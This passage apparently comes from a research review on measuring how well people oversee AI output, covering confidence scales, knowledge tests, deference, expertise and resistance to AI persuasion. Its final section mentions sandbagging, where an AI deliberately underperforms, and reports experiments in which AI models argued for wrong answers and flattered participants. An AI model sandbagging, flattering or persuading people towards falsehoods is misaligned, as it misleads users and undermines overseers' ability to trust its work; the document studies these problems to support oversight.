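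People who scored one point higher on the five-point scale were 6.9 percentage points more accurate, or about 0.8 more right answers out of 12. The scale explained 6% of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about .25. If scores on both measures follow bell curves, the person with the higher questionnaire score would be the more accurate one in about 58% of random pairs.

The effect is small but unlikely to be chance (p < .001). It may understate the scale's value, because a test of only 12 statements measures accuracy imprecisely. If accuracy on the task had a reliability of .50, the scale's correlation with people's long-run accuracy would be about .35. General suspicion is also unlikely to explain the effect, because someone who rejected every statement would have scored only 50%. In another of the studies, with 290 people, scores on the scale were almost uncorrelated (.01) with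 a tendency to give answers that make oneself look good.

It is less clear why high scorers did better. Lau and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so people could do better simply by giving firm answers more often. When a relevant link was available, scoring one point higher on the scale was associated with 3.5 percentage points more right answers and 3.5 points fewer "unsure" answers, though neither difference was statistically significant. The three types of response add up to 100%, so firm wrong answers were about equally common at all levels of the scale. High scorers may have resolved more of their doubts about these statements, but there is no sign that they gave fewer firm wrong answers.

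Most of the advantage came from statements without a relevant link, where people who scored one point higher on the scale gave 10.3 points more right answers. Lau and colleagues think high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, even though the instructions said this was unnecessary. If so, the scale should predict checking at least as well as it predicted accuracy, but it explained only 2% of the variation in how much people said they had checked. That may be because people described their checking in a single answer, which is a crude measure.

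High scorers might also have known more about the topics to begin with, which the researchers didn't measure and list as a limitation. In an earlier study of 376 people, they tested one kind of reasoning with four puzzles that had tempting wrong answers. Scores on the scale did not reliably predict performance on the puzzles, though many participants in online studies have seen similar puzzles before.

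The scale may also partly measure how readily people agree with statements, because agreeing with all 13 gives the highest score. In the sample of 290, people who reported an emotional attachment to AI scored somewhat higher on critical thinking about it (a correlation of .28), as did those who reported depending on it (.19). A habit of agreeing could produce both results. But the correlation with dependence was close to zero in the sample of 376, so this is only a possibility.

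### Knowing about AI and working well with it

GLAT scores have also predicted performance, though on a task that involved little oversight. Jin and colleagues had 83 students with medical, healthcare or nursing backgrounds interpret charts of nurses' work in a simulated ward. The students first worked alone, then interpreted new data with a chatbot's help. Each time, they wrote a 100-word answer and took a six-question quiz.

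The researchers used GLAT scores to predict how well students did with the chatbot, controlling for their unassisted performance, their skill at reading charts and their self-rated ability with ChatGPT. A GLAT score one standard deviation higher was associated with an assisted score 0.22 standard deviations higher (p = .040). The 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, so the true effect could be very small. Adding GLAT to the other predictors explained about 4 percentage points more of the variation in assisted scores. Self-rated ability with ChatGPT had a slightly negative but not statistically significant effect (−0.16).

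This supports using a knowledge test over a self-rating, but it is weak evidence of who would catch the AI's mistakes. The researchers didn't plant errors in the chatbot's answers, and they had given it background information to make it more accurate. A student could therefore do well by asking good questions and believing the replies, which is productive use but not oversight. Students' performance alone hardly predicted their performance with help (0.10), perhaps because the chatbot did much of the work or because the task was too short to measure individuals well.

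### Do sceptics catch more errors?

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to testing oversight. In the study, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The instructions said that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand to control the errors. Each person checked ten figures. The first three were either all correct or all incorrect, to see whether early impressions mattered. Only the last seven, four of which were incorrect, counted towards the score.

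A week earlier, 3,187 people had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The researchers invited all of them to the checking task, but only 1,230 completed it, so the findings about attitudes come from fewer than half of the participants. The delay made the survey less likely to influence how people did the task.

Attitudes did predict error detection. People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and the experimental conditions. Attitudes also predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

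But the sceptics also wrongly flagged more correct figures, so at least part of the difference was response bias. Flagging more helped in this task because most of the scored figures were wrong. If someone flagged an extra 10% of the wrong figures and an extra 10% of the right ones, their accuracy would rise by 1.4 percentage points. In a job where only 2% of outputs are wrong, the same change would lower their accuracy by 9.6 points. The best response bias depends on the job's error rate and stakes, so whether sceptics make better overseers does too.

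In a word-puzzle experiment, Benk and Miller found that knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not response bias. Attitudes may mostly predict response bias instead, in which case a knowledge test and an attitude scale would complement each other. To check this, researchers would need to give both to the same people and report their hits and false alarms separately.

Scepticism can't make up for missing knowledge. People in the emissions experiment caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

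The design of the task also affected how readily people objected. When they had to type in a correction for each figure they flagged, they flagged fewer figures, both right and wrong. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, and neither did seeing three right or three wrong figures at the start. An employer can't use an attitude score from a survey to predict how someone will respond when a particular screen requires extra work.

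### What an employer could use a score for

Self-ratings can help with planning a course because they show how capable people feel. Someone who is confident but does badly on a knowledge test may need different teaching from someone who knows the material but lacks confidence. Self-ratings are a poor way to judge whether the course worked, because people could feel more capable afterward without catching any more errors.

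A knowledge test shows whether someone knows, for example, that an AI summary can misreport its source. This is useful for finding people who lack the basics, and GLAT is most precise for people with somewhat below-average knowledge. But the questions can go out of date. One GLAT question, about whether a language model can accurately summarise the latest market trends, tests whether people know that a model's training data stops at a certain date. Many AI systems can now search the web, so a well-informed candidate might be marked wrong.

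The case that scales of checking habits are related to oversight is stronger, but not strong enough to justify using them to choose individuals. If an employer shortlisted the top fifth of applicants on a scale that correlated .25 with fact-checking skill, more than a third of the shortlist would still be below average at fact-checking. Unlike Lau and colleagues' participants, applicants would also have a reason to say that they check everything. Lau and colleagues suggest using their scale to identify people who might benefit from support, but note that nobody has yet established how well it predicts behaviour in applied settings. When the scale is used to offer support, a mistake does little harm, since the worst outcome is usually an unnecessary lesson or a missed one.

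None of these scores can replace a count of the errors someone catches. A hospital could use them to decide what to teach its radiologists, but to find out who notices when a report omits a bleed, it would have to test them on reports with that error.

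## Is oversight one skill, several, or expertise under another name?

A hospital can test its radiologists on AI-drafted reports to find out who catches the errors. Those who do might also be unusually good at spotting defects in AI-written software, or their skill might be limited to radiology. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by giving people several oversight tests and checking which scores correlate.

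Suppose a group of people takes four tests, two about computer code and two about contracts. In each field, they look for errors in AI output on one test, and an AI argues for a wrong answer on the other. The table gives made-up correlations that would fit each hypothesis.

| Pair of tests | One skill | Several skills | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in code, errors in contracts | .50 | .50 | .10 |
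| Errors in code, wrong arguments about code | .50 | .10 | .50 |
| Errors in code, wrong arguments about contracts | .50 | .10 | .10 |

Suppose people take two tests on code and two on contracts. In each subject, one test measures whether they find an AI's errors, and the other measures whether they keep a right answer when an AI argues against it. If oversight is one skill, people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other three. If it is several skills, people who find errors in code also find them in contracts, but an AI may easily talk them out of a right answer. If it is expertise, programmers do well on both code tests and lawyers do well on both contract tests.

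General intelligence could also produce high correlations throughout, as in the early test of social intelligence, so researchers have to measure the rival explanations and remove their influence. Among people with equal knowledge, the correlation between two tests is

remaining correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₖ × r₂ₖ) ÷ √[(1 − r₁ₖ²) × (1 − r₂ₖ²)]

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₖ and r₂ₖ are their correlations with a knowledge exam. Suppose both code tests correlate .60 with a programming exam. If they correlate .36 with each other, nothing remains, and knowledge explains the whole relationship. If they correlate .60 with each other, .38 remains.

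The exam must measure programming knowledge reliably, though. Suppose the two tests correlate .51 only because both draw on that knowledge. If the exam's reliability is only .70, controlling for exam scores would still leave a correlation of .24 between the tests, which researchers could easily mistake for an oversight skill.

### Working alone and working with AI

Existing studies fill in only parts of such a table. Riedl and Weidmann provide the best evidence that doing well with an AI differs from knowing the subject. Their main dataset covers 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People first answered three questions alone, then nine others with a chatbot. Each person's chatbot ran on a randomly assigned model, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Both models date from 2024 and are weak by current standards.

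People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16.

They then fitted an item response model that gives each person two abilities:

log-odds of a right answer alone = solo ability − difficulty alone

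log-odds of a right answer with AI = ability with AI − difficulty with AI

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Each question has its own difficulty in each condition, so happening to get questions that suited the AI doesn't make someone look more able. This model was much better than a model with one ability per person at predicting answers that the researchers had held back. That alone doesn't show that the two abilities are distinct, because AI help also shrank the differences between people, which a one-ability model may handle badly. The correlation between the two abilities, which is more informative, was .34 in the full sample, with a plausible range of .15 to .54.

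The correlation was .64 (.48 to .79) among people who had also answered a second set of three questions alone. This higher figure is probably the better guide, because the extra questions give a better measure of solo ability. Squaring it suggests that the two abilities share about 41% of their variation. Even at the top of the range, 38% of the variation in ability with AI would be unrelated to solo ability. On these questions, subject knowledge explains much of the difference in how well people do with AI, but not all of it. The rest could be a separate skill, or partly patience with a chatbot. Each person used only one model, so the data can't show whether someone who works well with GPT-4o would work equally well with another AI.

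Three solo questions are too few to rank individuals, but they can still show that people differ. If all 667 people had a 55.5% chance of getting each question right, about 114 would get all three right, compared with about 158 if half the group had a 35.5% chance and the other half a 75.5% chance. Luck would rarely produce a gap that large, so researchers could be confident that people differed. But 37% of the people who got exactly two questions right would belong to the weaker half. Similarly, short records from many people can show that two abilities are distinct without showing who has more of either.

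### How much of that ability is oversight?

Someone can do well with a chatbot by asking a clear question and copying a correct reply, which involves no oversight. Riedl and Weidmann argue that people did more than copy, because they also improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself. The improvement was large enough to raise a 40% chance of success to about 60%. However, a question counted as unsolvable if the AI got it right no more than half the time in separate tests, so the chatbot may sometimes have given the right answer during the conversation, perhaps because the person asked in a helpful way.

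Better evidence comes from people who gave their own answer before consulting the AI. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer or the AI's usual answer was right, but not both. The rate at which people kept their own right answers and the rate at which they switched to the AI's right answers added up to 1.47. That total would be 1 if people switched equally often whether or not the AI was right. It was only about 1.02 in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews.

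Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public datasets covering 1,074 people, and two of the datasets give similarly low figures. In an art-judging task, people kept 67% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and adopted 31% of the AI's right answers when their own were wrong, a sum of 0.97. For dermatologists judging skin conditions, the sum was 0.95. The chatbot users may have done better because they could question the AI, or because a mathematics answer is easier to check than an opinion about a painting.

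Another of Riedl and Weidmann's analyses suggests that the ability is mostly skill at using AI productively. They isolated the part that solo ability does not predict and looked at where it helped. On an average question, being one standard deviation better on this part would raise a 50% chance of success to about 66%. On a question one standard deviation harder for GPT-4o but no harder for people, it would raise the chance to only about 54%. Skill at catching errors should instead help more on questions that are harder for the AI, because the AI is wrong more often on them.

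The link they found with perspective-taking fits this reading. A language model rated people's messages for signs that they were thinking about what information the AI had and needed. The ratings correlated .22 with the part of the ability that solo performance did not predict. Some of the signs, such as asking the AI whether it could be wrong, are close to oversight. Others, such as explaining the goal, are good communication, and a few are politeness. An employer who selected people for this ability might get excellent users of AI who were no better than average at noticing its mistakes.

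### Judgement and deference

Oversight is easier to isolate when the AI's advice is fixed, because people can't improve the advice by asking better questions. Riedl and Weidmann's second dataset, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, has this design. Of its 1,621 people, 283 worked alone and 1,338 saw an AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation before responding. Each person did one of three tasks: judging whether book reviews were positive, doing the same for beer reviews, or answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

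The researchers estimated two quantities for each person who received advice. *Judgement* is the person's average log-odds of being right, with equal weight on the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. *Deference* is half the difference between the person's log-odds on those two sets of questions, so a deferential person does well when the AI is right and badly when it is wrong.

| Task | AI accuracy | Spread in judgement | Spread in deference | Change in accuracy when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong |
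|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 84% | 0.90 | 0.45 | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 0.74 | 0.67 | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Logic questions | 65% | 0.77 | 0.73 | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

The spreads are standard deviations, and the last two columns compare people who had advice with people who worked alone. On two of the tasks, people differed nearly as much in deference as in judgement, but on book reviews they differed only about half as much in deference as in judgement. Advice lowered accuracy on all 23 items that the AI got wrong.

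A test that reports only total accuracy can hide these differences. Two people might have equal judgement on the logic questions but differ in deference, with one a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below. If the average person is right 70% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, the more deferential person will be right on 83% of the questions the AI gets right and 53% of those it gets wrong. The less deferential person will be right on 53% and 83%, respectively. If the AI is wrong on half the questions, both will score 68%, although the less deferential person will resist far more of its errors.

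Liu's analysis of the art task shows the same trade-off in raw scores. The 244 participants each judged 24 pictures, and the AI was wrong about five of them. People who were more accurate on those five tended to be less accurate on the other 19 (a correlation of −.42). If scores had depended mainly on general skill at art, the correlation would have been positive. The trade-off was weaker among the dermatologists.

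Oversight therefore seems to have at least two parts even within one task, much as signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias. But each person in the Bansal data did only one task, so we don't know whether someone who defers to an AI about beer reviews also defers to one about logic. If deference carries over between tasks, it would be a general trait that is relevant to oversight but, like response bias, is not a skill.

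### What 36 programmers noticed

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with coding agents comes closer to real oversight and compares perceived, behavioural and effective oversight in the same people. The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each did six short tasks in two rounds. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed.

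Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The researchers traced where each attempt went wrong:

- In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks.
- In 40, they examined a risk that was relevant to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect.
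- In 30, they recognised the defect.
- In 26, they fixed it. People fixed two more defects by other routes.

The largest drop-off was between checking anything at all and checking something relevant. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A good test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, then see whether the balance came to zero. Thinking of that test takes some understanding of how such code goes wrong, which looks more like programming expertise than general vigilance.

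Confidence was a very poor guide to effective oversight. In the first round, people rated their confidence at 4.30 out of 5 on average when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left unfixed.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. When people said they had been more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and were more likely to have caught the defect. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check measurably more than people who gave themselves low ratings. An employer therefore couldn't use these ratings to choose between candidates, though they might help people notice when they have been less careful than usual.

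Behaviour was more closely linked to success. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though part of the difference must be the time needed to make the fix. They also went without typing for 62% of the time on successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate success from failure. A log that counts clicks and messages could therefore miss time spent reading, which may be the most useful activity.

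The experiment also provides little sign that catching silent defects is a stable trait. Sixteen participants caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other. Given the totals for each round, six must have caught both and 13 neither, excluding one person with a missing result. The correlation between catching the first defect and catching the second was therefore only about .11. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about .4, and the large differences in difficulty between tasks may have lowered the estimate.

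Success varied with circumstances. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to that last figure.

Skill at Python was the only personal characteristic that predicted success. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, and the correlation between skill and success was .34. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If a single defect really has a reliability of .11, a score based on two has a reliability of about .20, and skill at Python would correlate about .77 with people's long-run ability to catch such defects. That figure is far too uncertain to rely on, but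 it shows that expertise could account for most of the consistent differences between these programmers.

### Does the expert catch the AI's mistakes?

Face recognition is a good area for testing the expertise hypothesis because standard tests of that expertise already exist. Police and border staff often review matches proposed by software. In *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) gave a recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared their judgements of how similar faces look with those of six algorithms. The best recognisers agreed with the algorithms most. *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, a summary from the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society at a co-author's university, puts the difference at 15% or more, depending on the algorithm.

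Dobolyi concludes in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) that organisations should measure how good a reviewer is at the task, just as they would with an AI model. This is sensible, but the study measured how often people agreed with the algorithms, not whether they caught the algorithms' errors. A reviewer who is better at the task can still catch fewer of those errors. Suppose an algorithm gets 50 of 1,000 comparisons wrong, and an expert working alone also gets 50 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the expert will be right on about 47 of the 50 comparisons the algorithm got wrong. If half of her errors are on those same comparisons, she will be right on only 25. A weaker reviewer who is right 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to the algorithm's, would be right on about 42.

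The weaker reviewer would also object to about 142 correct results, compared with the expert's 25, so an employer might still prefer the expert. But the example shows why accuracy alone doesn't determine who will correct an AI. Shi and colleagues similarly found that humans corrected more of one model's errors than a second, more accurate model did.

A job title is also a poor measure of expertise. Carragher and Hancock (2022) cite a study in which passport officers were no better on average than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. Luck explains some of that range but seems unlikely to explain most of it.

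Liu's comparison of answers before and after advice shows that expertise explains more in some tasks than in others. In a trip-planning task, when the AI's advice was misleading, 258 people were right 47% of the time before seeing it and 46% afterwards. Most of those who ended up wrong had probably started out wrong, so they needed to know more about the task. In the art task, however, misleading advice cut accuracy from 51% to 34%, so many people must have given up a correct answer. Knowing more might still have made them more confident in it.

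The dermatologists, who had an average of about 15 years' experience, fell only from 51% to 44%. Expertise may have protected them, although the two tasks were so different that the comparison is weak. They also rejected 90% of the correct advice that could have fixed their own mistakes. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews research that fits this result, in which experts tend to rely on AI too little and novices too much. Someone who seems to oversee AI well when its advice is misleading may therefore be an expert who rarely accepts its advice. But knowledge did not predict response bias in Benk and Miller's word puzzles, so experts do not always differ from novices in this way.

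### General ability as a rival explanation

There is little direct evidence about general intelligence. The most careful study, *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025), tested how well people tell photographs of real people from AI-generated faces. This involves noticing when AI output only looks right, but it is not quite oversight because nobody is checking an AI's work. People saw 75 pairs of faces, each for about a second and a half, and had to pick the real face in each pair.

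The test shows that a narrow skill of this kind can be measured. Its internal consistency was .80, and when 100 people retook it a week later, their two sets of scores correlated at .70. The designers had to use images from an older generator because nearly everyone would have been guessing on images from newer ones.

In the first of two studies, 250 people also took tests of face recognition and object recognition, which is the ability to tell similar-looking things apart. Experience with AI was unrelated to performance. Object recognition explained 14% to 23% of the reliable differences in performance, depending on the statistical model. A second study of 250 people added measures of general intelligence, and object recognition was again the better predictor.

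The claim that object recognition matters more than face recognition is less certain. Their raw correlations with the AI-face test were almost the same (.22 and .20), and the two abilities overlapped so much (.81 in one model) that separating them depends heavily on the statistical model. In *Too good to be true*, 36 people with exceptional face recognition beat a typical sample by 15% at spotting AI faces, but beat a group of motivated, higher-performing people by only 7%. This suggests that effort may account for part of the advantage.

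Whichever ability matters most, it may not extend beyond images. *Human Detection of AI-Generated Faces and Voices is Not Domain-General* reports a preregistered study in which people tried to identify both. They correctly judged 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices, and the study found no evidence that people who did better on one did better on the other. This is some evidence against a general ability to detect AI fakes. But 54% is close to the 50% expected by chance, so many people were probably guessing about the voices, and guesses wouldn't correlate with their scores on faces.

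People's general style of thinking has not been a reliable predictor either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in plans and drafts written by an AI. Each additional point on a scale of actively open-minded thinking, which is meant to measure willingness to consider other views, was associated with 28% lower odds of a correct judgement. One surprising result shouldn't carry much weight, but it is a reason not to assume that every trait that sounds like good thinking will help.

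### A warning from assessment centres

Employers have run into a similar problem with assessment centres, where job candidates go through several exercises, such as a group discussion, a role play and a pile of urgent paperwork, and trained assessors rate them on the same skills in each. If the ratings measure skills, a candidate's leadership rating in the discussion should be similar to their leadership rating in the role play. In 1982, Sackett and Dreher found that ratings of leadership and planning within one exercise tended to agree more closely than ratings of leadership across two exercises.

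One explanation is that assessors let their general impression of how someone did in an exercise influence every rating for that exercise. Another, which later researchers have defended, is that the ratings are accurate and people perform differently in different situations. This would be a large person-by-task interaction, which better training for assessors would not remove.

Another reply is that the skills become visible when testers average over enough exercises. Suppose 10% of the variation in a single rating comes from the skill it names, 40% from the person's overall performance in that exercise, and 50% from error. Two skills rated in one exercise would then correlate .40, but the same skill rated in two exercises would correlate only .10. If the other influences are independent from one exercise to the next, the skill would account for 40% of the variation in an average over six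 exercises and 80% in an average over 36.

An oversight test could easily repeat this mistake. A designer might have candidates review a medical report, check some code and debate an AI, then score "scepticism", "thoroughness" and "judgement" in each. Those scores might mostly show who did well on the code, rather than measure three separate skills. Until researchers have shown that candidates' scores for a named skill are consistent across exercises, it would be more honest to report one score for each exercise.

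### The study that could decide between them

To separate the three hypotheses, researchers would need to vary the kind of failure and the subject independently, and test the same people on every combination. They might use factual errors, omissions and persuasive wrong arguments, each in basic programming, personal finance and health. Subjects like these are better than radiology or contract law because ordinary adults vary widely in how much they know about them, whereas few people are experts in several professions.

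With ten failures in each of the nine combinations, each person would see 90 failures. If a quarter of the outputs contained a failure and each output took two minutes, the tests would take about 12 hours per person, preferably spread over several days. Researchers could give each person only some of the combinations, but would then need more people.

The study would need many people in any case. If scores based on ten failures have a reliability of .53, as in the earlier example, and two underlying skills correlate .50, a study of 1,000 people would estimate that correlation to within about .11. With 36 people, the margin of error would be almost .6, too wide to distinguish one skill from two unrelated ones.

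Participants would also need to take a good exam in each subject and a test of general intelligence. If the correlations across subjects disappeared once researchers controlled for intelligence, a new oversight test would add little to the tests employers already have. If skill at catching factual errors still correlated across subjects but did not correlate with skill at judging persuasive arguments, employers would need a separate score for each skill.

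Researchers could also test people on the same errors in drafts they believe a human wrote. Catching the errors there takes subject knowledge and careful reading, but no skill specific to AI. If scores on the two kinds of draft ranked people in the same order, after allowing for measurement error, an employer could test candidates on human-written work, which would not need updating every time the AI changed.

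## Can resisting AI persuasion and detecting sandbagging be scored as skills?

A test that counts how many planted errors someone catches can't easily measure whether they resist an AI's wrong arguments or notice sandbagging, which is when an AI deliberately performs below its ability. An AI can adapt its argument to each objection, and a sandbagging AI's work may contain no false statements.

### Why stubbornness is a bad score

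The simplest way to score resistance is to have an AI argue for wrong answers and count how often a person keeps the right one. Someone who never listens to the AI would get full marks, but would also ignore it when it correctly pointed out a bleed they had missed. A test therefore has to include arguments for right answers too, and score the difference:

discernment = movement towards the AI's answer when it is right − movement towards it when it is wrong

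Movement can be how often the person adopts the AI's answer, or how much they raise the probability they assign to that answer. The table shows three invented candidates.

| | Adopts the AI's answer when it is right | Adopts it when it is wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Grace | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Hannah | 75% | 30% | 45 points |

Farid would score highest on a test that used only wrong arguments, even though he is as poor as Grace at telling good arguments from bad ones. Only Hannah's decisions depend on whether the AI is right. If movement is measured as switching answers, discernment equals the rate of correct switching plus the rate of correct refusal, minus 1.

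Fake news researchers have already built a test that works this way. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*, Maertens and colleagues (2023) had people label 20 headlines as real or fake, with ten of each. Discernment is the number of headlines labelled correctly. Distrust is the number of "fake" labels beyond ten, and naivety is the number of "real" labels beyond ten. Someone who calls everything fake catches all ten fakes, but scores only 10 out of 20 for discernment and gets the maximum distrust score. The test takes less than two minutes, partly because nobody argues back. For the same reason, it is a doubtful substitute for a test of resistance to AI arguments, though its scoring is a good model for one.

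Even a good discernment score doesn't prove that someone can judge an argument. A person could keep every answer they feel sure of and adopt the AI's answer to everything else. If they are usually right when they feel sure, they will switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong, even if they ignore its arguments. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suspect that this strategy partly explains why people did well when they questioned an unreliable assistant in a study by Bowman and colleagues. They reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. But this may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, so it doesn't confirm their suspicion.

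Examiners can deal with this by recording people's confidence first and comparing cases where they felt equally sure. They can also show some people the AI's answer without any argument, to see what the argument adds.

### Assistants that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used both of these checks in four experiments. People answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI that argued for the answer the researchers assigned it. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it disagreed with everyone, which showed how much its record had affected their willingness to follow it.

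The table gives the share of people in the first three experiments who adopted the AI's answer in that fifth conversation. "Feedback" means that people learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback | AI had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person unsure (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Person unsure (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
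| Person confident and correct (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Person confident and correct (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the AI's influence, since the difference between 38% and 48% is within chance. With feedback, people learned, but not fully. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong AI's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% still took its advice. Some of them would have switched anyway, since Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people this unsure would switch by chance. Even so, a questionnaire about trust would have made these students look more resistant than they were.

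An examiner therefore has to decide whether to give test-takers feedback. A test with feedback largely measures how quickly people learn that a source is bad, while a test without it depends more on how well they judge each argument. Overseers at work often get no feedback, or get it months late.

To estimate discernment, Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's record did not indicate whether it was right this time. People adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, a discernment of 10 points. According to their statistical model, discernment rose from about 1 point for people who began 50% confident in their own answers to about 17 points for people who began 90% confident. Almost all of the increase came from people who began with the correct answer, because they were much harder to talk out of it when they were confident. A test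 full of questions that candidates know nothing about would therefore give nearly everyone a score close to zero.

The third experiment suggests that arguments can help people as well as mislead them. Some participants saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct. In the early rounds without feedback, they followed this advice 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, so they showed no discernment. Those who could discuss the question adopted right answers 81% of the time and wrong ones 48%. The discussion made people more likely to accept a false answer, but it also gave them arguments to judge. A candidate who refuses to discuss the question to protect their score would lose that benefit.

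Skill at seeing through human arguments may not carry over to AI. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. For an AI adviser, the figures were 78% and 63%. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, was 32 points with human advisers and 15 with the AI, although chance could explain the difference.

Some candidates would also face an easier opponent than others. When Jones and colleagues' AI had to defend a false answer, it conceded in 8% of conversations overall, but in 54% of those about a puzzle involving a sourdough starter. Once it conceded, its success rate fell from 71% to 8%. People who pushed back were more likely to get a concession, which might reasonably count as skill, but so were people who happened to get the sourdough puzzle, which was luck. The difficulty also depends on the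 model. The researchers used GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of comparable conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, and early flattery was associated with more successful persuasion. GPT-5 also never conceded in 702 conversations.

Other experiments use wrong advice almost exclusively. In the study of people's willingness to say "I don't know", the researchers asked about film details that the AI usually got wrong. People were right 27% of the time without AI and 9% with it, or 16% when they were paid for correct answers. Access to the AI also reduced the share of people who admitted ignorance from 44% to 3% and raised average confidence from 30% to 76%. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the researchers chose these details so that nobody could attribute the drop in accuracy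 to sensible trust in a reliable tool. But if the study had been used to test individuals, someone who ignored the AI on principle would have scored near the top.

### When the AI is usually right

Overseers more often work with a system that is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which participants knew the AI was usually right. In the first, 192 people each answered four hard two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer before and after questioning an older OpenAI model. The researchers had obtained the model's own answers beforehand, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

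People moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong, so discernment averaged 0.71. Someone who began at 50% would have ended at about 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one. People could partly tell right answers from wrong ones but still moved a long way towards the wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer.

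A score for any one person would have been almost meaningless, because it included only one wrong answer. People still reached the correct answer after 72 of the 192 wrong answers. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model switched to supporting the correct answer, so the person may only have had to agree with it. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. That looks like real skill at questioning an AI, but much of it depends on the AI being inconsistent, so it might help less with a newer model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

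People who read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation moved less towards its preferred answer than the others did (1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60). They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. An examiner comparing scores from two workplaces would therefore have to know whether both present AI advice in the same way.

The second study comes closer to a proper test of individuals. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes doing research online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers again moved further towards its answers when it was right than when it was wrong, by 0.72 in log-odds. But their research left them more confident in its answers even when it was wrong, which Recchia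 and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes.

The freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time on average, and their scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 6 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points on 48 equally hard questions. The scores probably varied so little because many people accepted most of what GPT-4 told them. Anyone who accepted everything would have scored exactly 75%, and an examiner could not have distinguished them from a diligent researcher by total score.

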